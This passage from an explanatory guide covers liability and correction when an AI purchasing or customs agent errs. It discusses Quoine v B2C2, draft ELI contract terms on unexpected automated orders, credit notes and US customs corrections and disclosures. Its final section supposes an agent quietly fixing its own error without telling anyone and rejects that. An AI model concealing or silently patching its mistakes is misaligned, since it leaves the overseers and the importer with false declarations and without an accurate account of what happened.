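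The majority also considered whose knowledge would matter if there had been a relevant mistake. Because the programs were deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), it looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew from when he wrote the code until the contract was made. It asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the fallback price, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. The trial judge had found that he chose the price mainly to keep the software running and protect B2C2. His email didn't help Quoine because he wrote it after the trades.

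Jonathan Mance dissented. He agreed that the common-law rule on mistake didn't fit, but he would have let Quoine undo the trades under the court's more flexible equitable powers. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. He found the answer obvious, since Boonen himself had recognised a serious error as soon as he saw the trades. Reversing them would not have harmed any third party either. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote. The majority rejected his test as artificial, because the traders had chosen to deal through software without reserving a right to review the results.

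It is unclear how the majority's approach would apply to a language model, since nobody programs a model to order exactly 20,000 lamps, and its developer knows nothing about the deal. The trial judge expected the law to develop for artificial intelligence. The majority also considered what the person running the program knew, and that test is easier to apply to an AI agent. If the supplier's staff saw that their system was accepting absurd orders and left it on to profit from them, that would count against the supplier. If nobody had noticed, the importer would probably lose under the majority's approach but have a good chance under Mance's.

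Quoine had also posted a statement on its website that it could cancel trades at an "aberrant value". The courts held that the statement wasn't part of its contract with B2C2. A company that wants a right to cancel mistaken orders should therefore put it in the contract that both sides sign.

#### The European Law Institute's draft terms

Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) offer wording for such a right in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*. They are preparing the terms for the European Law Institute in collaboration with UNCITRAL. Version 7, dated May 28, 2026, is a working draft that the institute has not approved or adopted.

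The draft has three definitions of an "unexpected outcome". Suppose the importer's framework contract allows automated orders of up to 5,000 lamps and lets the importer set a lower limit for its agent, which it sets at 2,400. A software update then disables the gateway's checks, and the agent orders too many lamps:

| Definition | An outcome is unexpected if | An order for 20,000 | An order for 3,000 |
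|---|---|---|---|
| A | It falls outside the limits or purposes in the contract | Unexpected | Expected |
| B | The parties could not reasonably have expected it | Probably unexpected | Probably expected |
| C | It departs from the limits or aims the user set in accordance with the contract | Unexpected | Unexpected |

Definition A gives the importer little protection if the contract has no quantity limit, since the agent's job is to order lamps. Definition C depends on settings that the supplier may never have seen.

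The draft then gives four options for who bears an unexpected outcome. Suppose the contract uses definition A and the agent orders 20,000 lamps. The importer either tells the supplier the same day that it doesn't want to be bound or notices the error only three weeks later:

| Option | Notice the same day | Notice after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| A: no notice needed | Not bound | Not bound |
| B: prompt notice, then both sides review the order | Bound unless the supplier agrees to release it | Bound unless the supplier agrees anyway |
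| C: prompt notice required, but no stated penalty for missing it | Not bound | Unclear |
| D: prompt notice required, or the excuse is lost | Not bound | Bound |

Under option D, the importer would lose its only protection in these terms against a $500,000 order because of the missed notice. Option B uses its own test of what the importer could reasonably have expected, but the importer should meet that test too.

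Options A, C and D are more generous to the importer than article 8 because they apply regardless of what the supplier knew. Under option A, a supplier that had made 18,000 extra lamps in good faith could be left with them. Option D is a fairer compromise, because the importer is better placed to spot its own error and has a strong reason to look for it quickly. The draft doesn't define "promptly", so the contract should set a deadline, such as noon on the business day after the supplier confirms the order.

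The draft also lets the parties list the automated systems they may use. In one version, a company that uses an unlisted system can't disown unexpected orders the system places. The importer should check that list before switching its agent to a new model.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission seeks to address legal uncertainty of AI-driven automated contracts* that the European Commission was considering whether to bring the UN model law into EU law or offer voluntary contract terms.

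### Correcting an invoice

If the price on an invoice was too high, the seller normally sends a credit note, which identifies the original invoice and reduces the amount due. If the lamp supplier bills $27 a lamp instead of $25, it should issue a credit note for $4,000. If the importer has already paid, it can ask for a refund or, if the supplier agrees, deduct the $4,000 from its next payment.

A corrected invoice is better for errors that a credit note can't fix, such as a wrong customer name or country of origin. It should also identify the original. Under EU VAT law, a document that changes an invoice and clearly refers to it counts as an invoice itself. If the German subsidiary wrongly charged a French shop €1,900 of German VAT, it should correct the invoice, make sure the shop receives the correction, and refund the tax if the shop has paid it.

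The agent also has to choose the right type of document. The European standard for structured invoices uses the code 381 for a credit note and 384 for a corrected invoice. In German, "Rechnungskorrektur" is a safer translation of "credit note" than "Gutschrift", because German VAT law uses "Gutschrift" for an invoice that the customer writes.

The credit note should say why it was issued, because the importer may need it for customs. If the importer declared $54,000 based on the wrong invoice, the contract and the credit note help show that the price was always $50,000. A credit note that mentions only a "price adjustment" could look like a rebate granted after import, which wouldn't reduce the customs value.

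### Correcting a US customs entry

Suppose the importer entered the lamps at 4% and later learns that the right rate was 10%, so it owes another $3,000. It can correct the entry, disclose the violation to CBP, or do both.

#### Post-summary corrections

An importer can use a post-summary correction to change an entry summary before liquidation, when CBP makes its final calculation of the duty. Under Federal Register rules that took effect on August 5, 2026, the importer generally has to file the correction within 300 days of entry or at least 15 days before the scheduled liquidation, whichever is earlier. For an entry dated March 15, 2027, the 300 days end on January 9, 2028.

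The correction must include a written explanation and at least one reason code. It can change the tariff code or the value, but not the importer of record, the port or the date of entry. The importer can't file a correction while CBP is reviewing the entry. It can pay the extra $3,000 at once or wait for CBP's bill, but it has to pay in full before correcting the same entry again.

Each correction replaces the whole entry summary, so an agent that fixes the tariff code also resends every other field. If it starts from an old draft, it could undo a correction the broker has made since. It should start from the latest version CBP accepted, change only the wrong fields and compare the two versions before a person approves the filing.

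#### Prior disclosure

A prior disclosure tells CBP about a violation before a formal investigation begins, or before the importer knows of one. Under the U.S. Code, it greatly reduces the maximum penalty:

| Level of fault | $3,000 of duty lost, no disclosure | $3,000 of duty lost, disclosure | No duty lost, no disclosure | No duty lost, disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $6,000 | Interest | $10,000 | $0 |
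| Gross negligence | $12,000 | Interest | $20,000 | $0 |
| Fraud | $70,000 | $3,000 | $70,000 | $5,000 |

The importer also owes the missing $3,000. For negligence and gross negligence, the penalty interest runs from liquidation. A year's interest at an assumed rate of 7% would be $210.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Prior disclosure* requires the importer to identify the goods and entries, explain how and when each false statement occurred, and give the correct information. The importer can supply missing information within 30 days. It must pay the lost duty with the disclosure or within 30 days of receiving CBP's calculation. If it discloses by phone, it must confirm the details in writing within 10 days. A post-summary correction may not contain all of this, so the importer shouldn't assume the correction will also reduce the penalty.

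Prompt disclosure matters because an investigation formally begins on the date CBP records that it has found facts suggesting a possible violation. An importer that didn't know about that record can still disclose, but it has to prove that it didn't know.

The disclosure also protects the importer only against penalties for the violations it covers. If the agent used the same wrong code on twelve entries and the importer discloses one, CBP can seek full penalties on the other eleven if it finds them. Field-by-field records let the importer find every affected entry with one search.

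Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Framework for correcting declarations and certifications*, a correction to some trade-agreement claims can count as voluntary if the importer makes it within 30 days of having reason to believe the claim was wrong. A warning in the agent's log might start that period even if no employee has read it.

### When the agent finds its own error

If an agent preparing an entry in April notices that it used the wrong tariff code in March, it should stop every pending filing that uses that code, including those prepared by other copies of the agent, and list the entries already filed under the code.

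The agent should also tell the customs broker and the head of purchasing at once, even if it doesn't yet know how the error happened. The message should state what the agent filed, what now appears correct, how much money is involved and when the next deadline falls. Similarly, the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) requires a broker who knows of a client's error to tell the client promptly, advise on how to correct it and keep a record of the communication.

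The gateway should suspend any automatic deletion of the relevant records and save the agent's instructions and settings before anyone changes them. Engineers in a hurry to fix the agent could overwrite the old settings and destroy the best evidence of what went wrong.

The agent must not correct an error without telling anyone. If it declared $5,000 too little in March, adding $5,000 to the April entry would leave two false declarations. If it ordered 20,000 lamps instead of 2,000, a new order for 2,000 could leave the importer with 22,000. Even a sensible correction can have legal consequences, so a person should decide whether to file it and whether to disclose the error to CBP.

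The importer can still authorise one automatic message for contracts, because it could lose the right to disown an order if it gives notice late. The gateway could send the supplier a fixed text: "We dispute order 1043 and do not intend to be bound by it. Please do not start production. Our head of purchasing will contact you today." The head of purchasing should receive a copy at the same time, and the gateway should keep proof of delivery.
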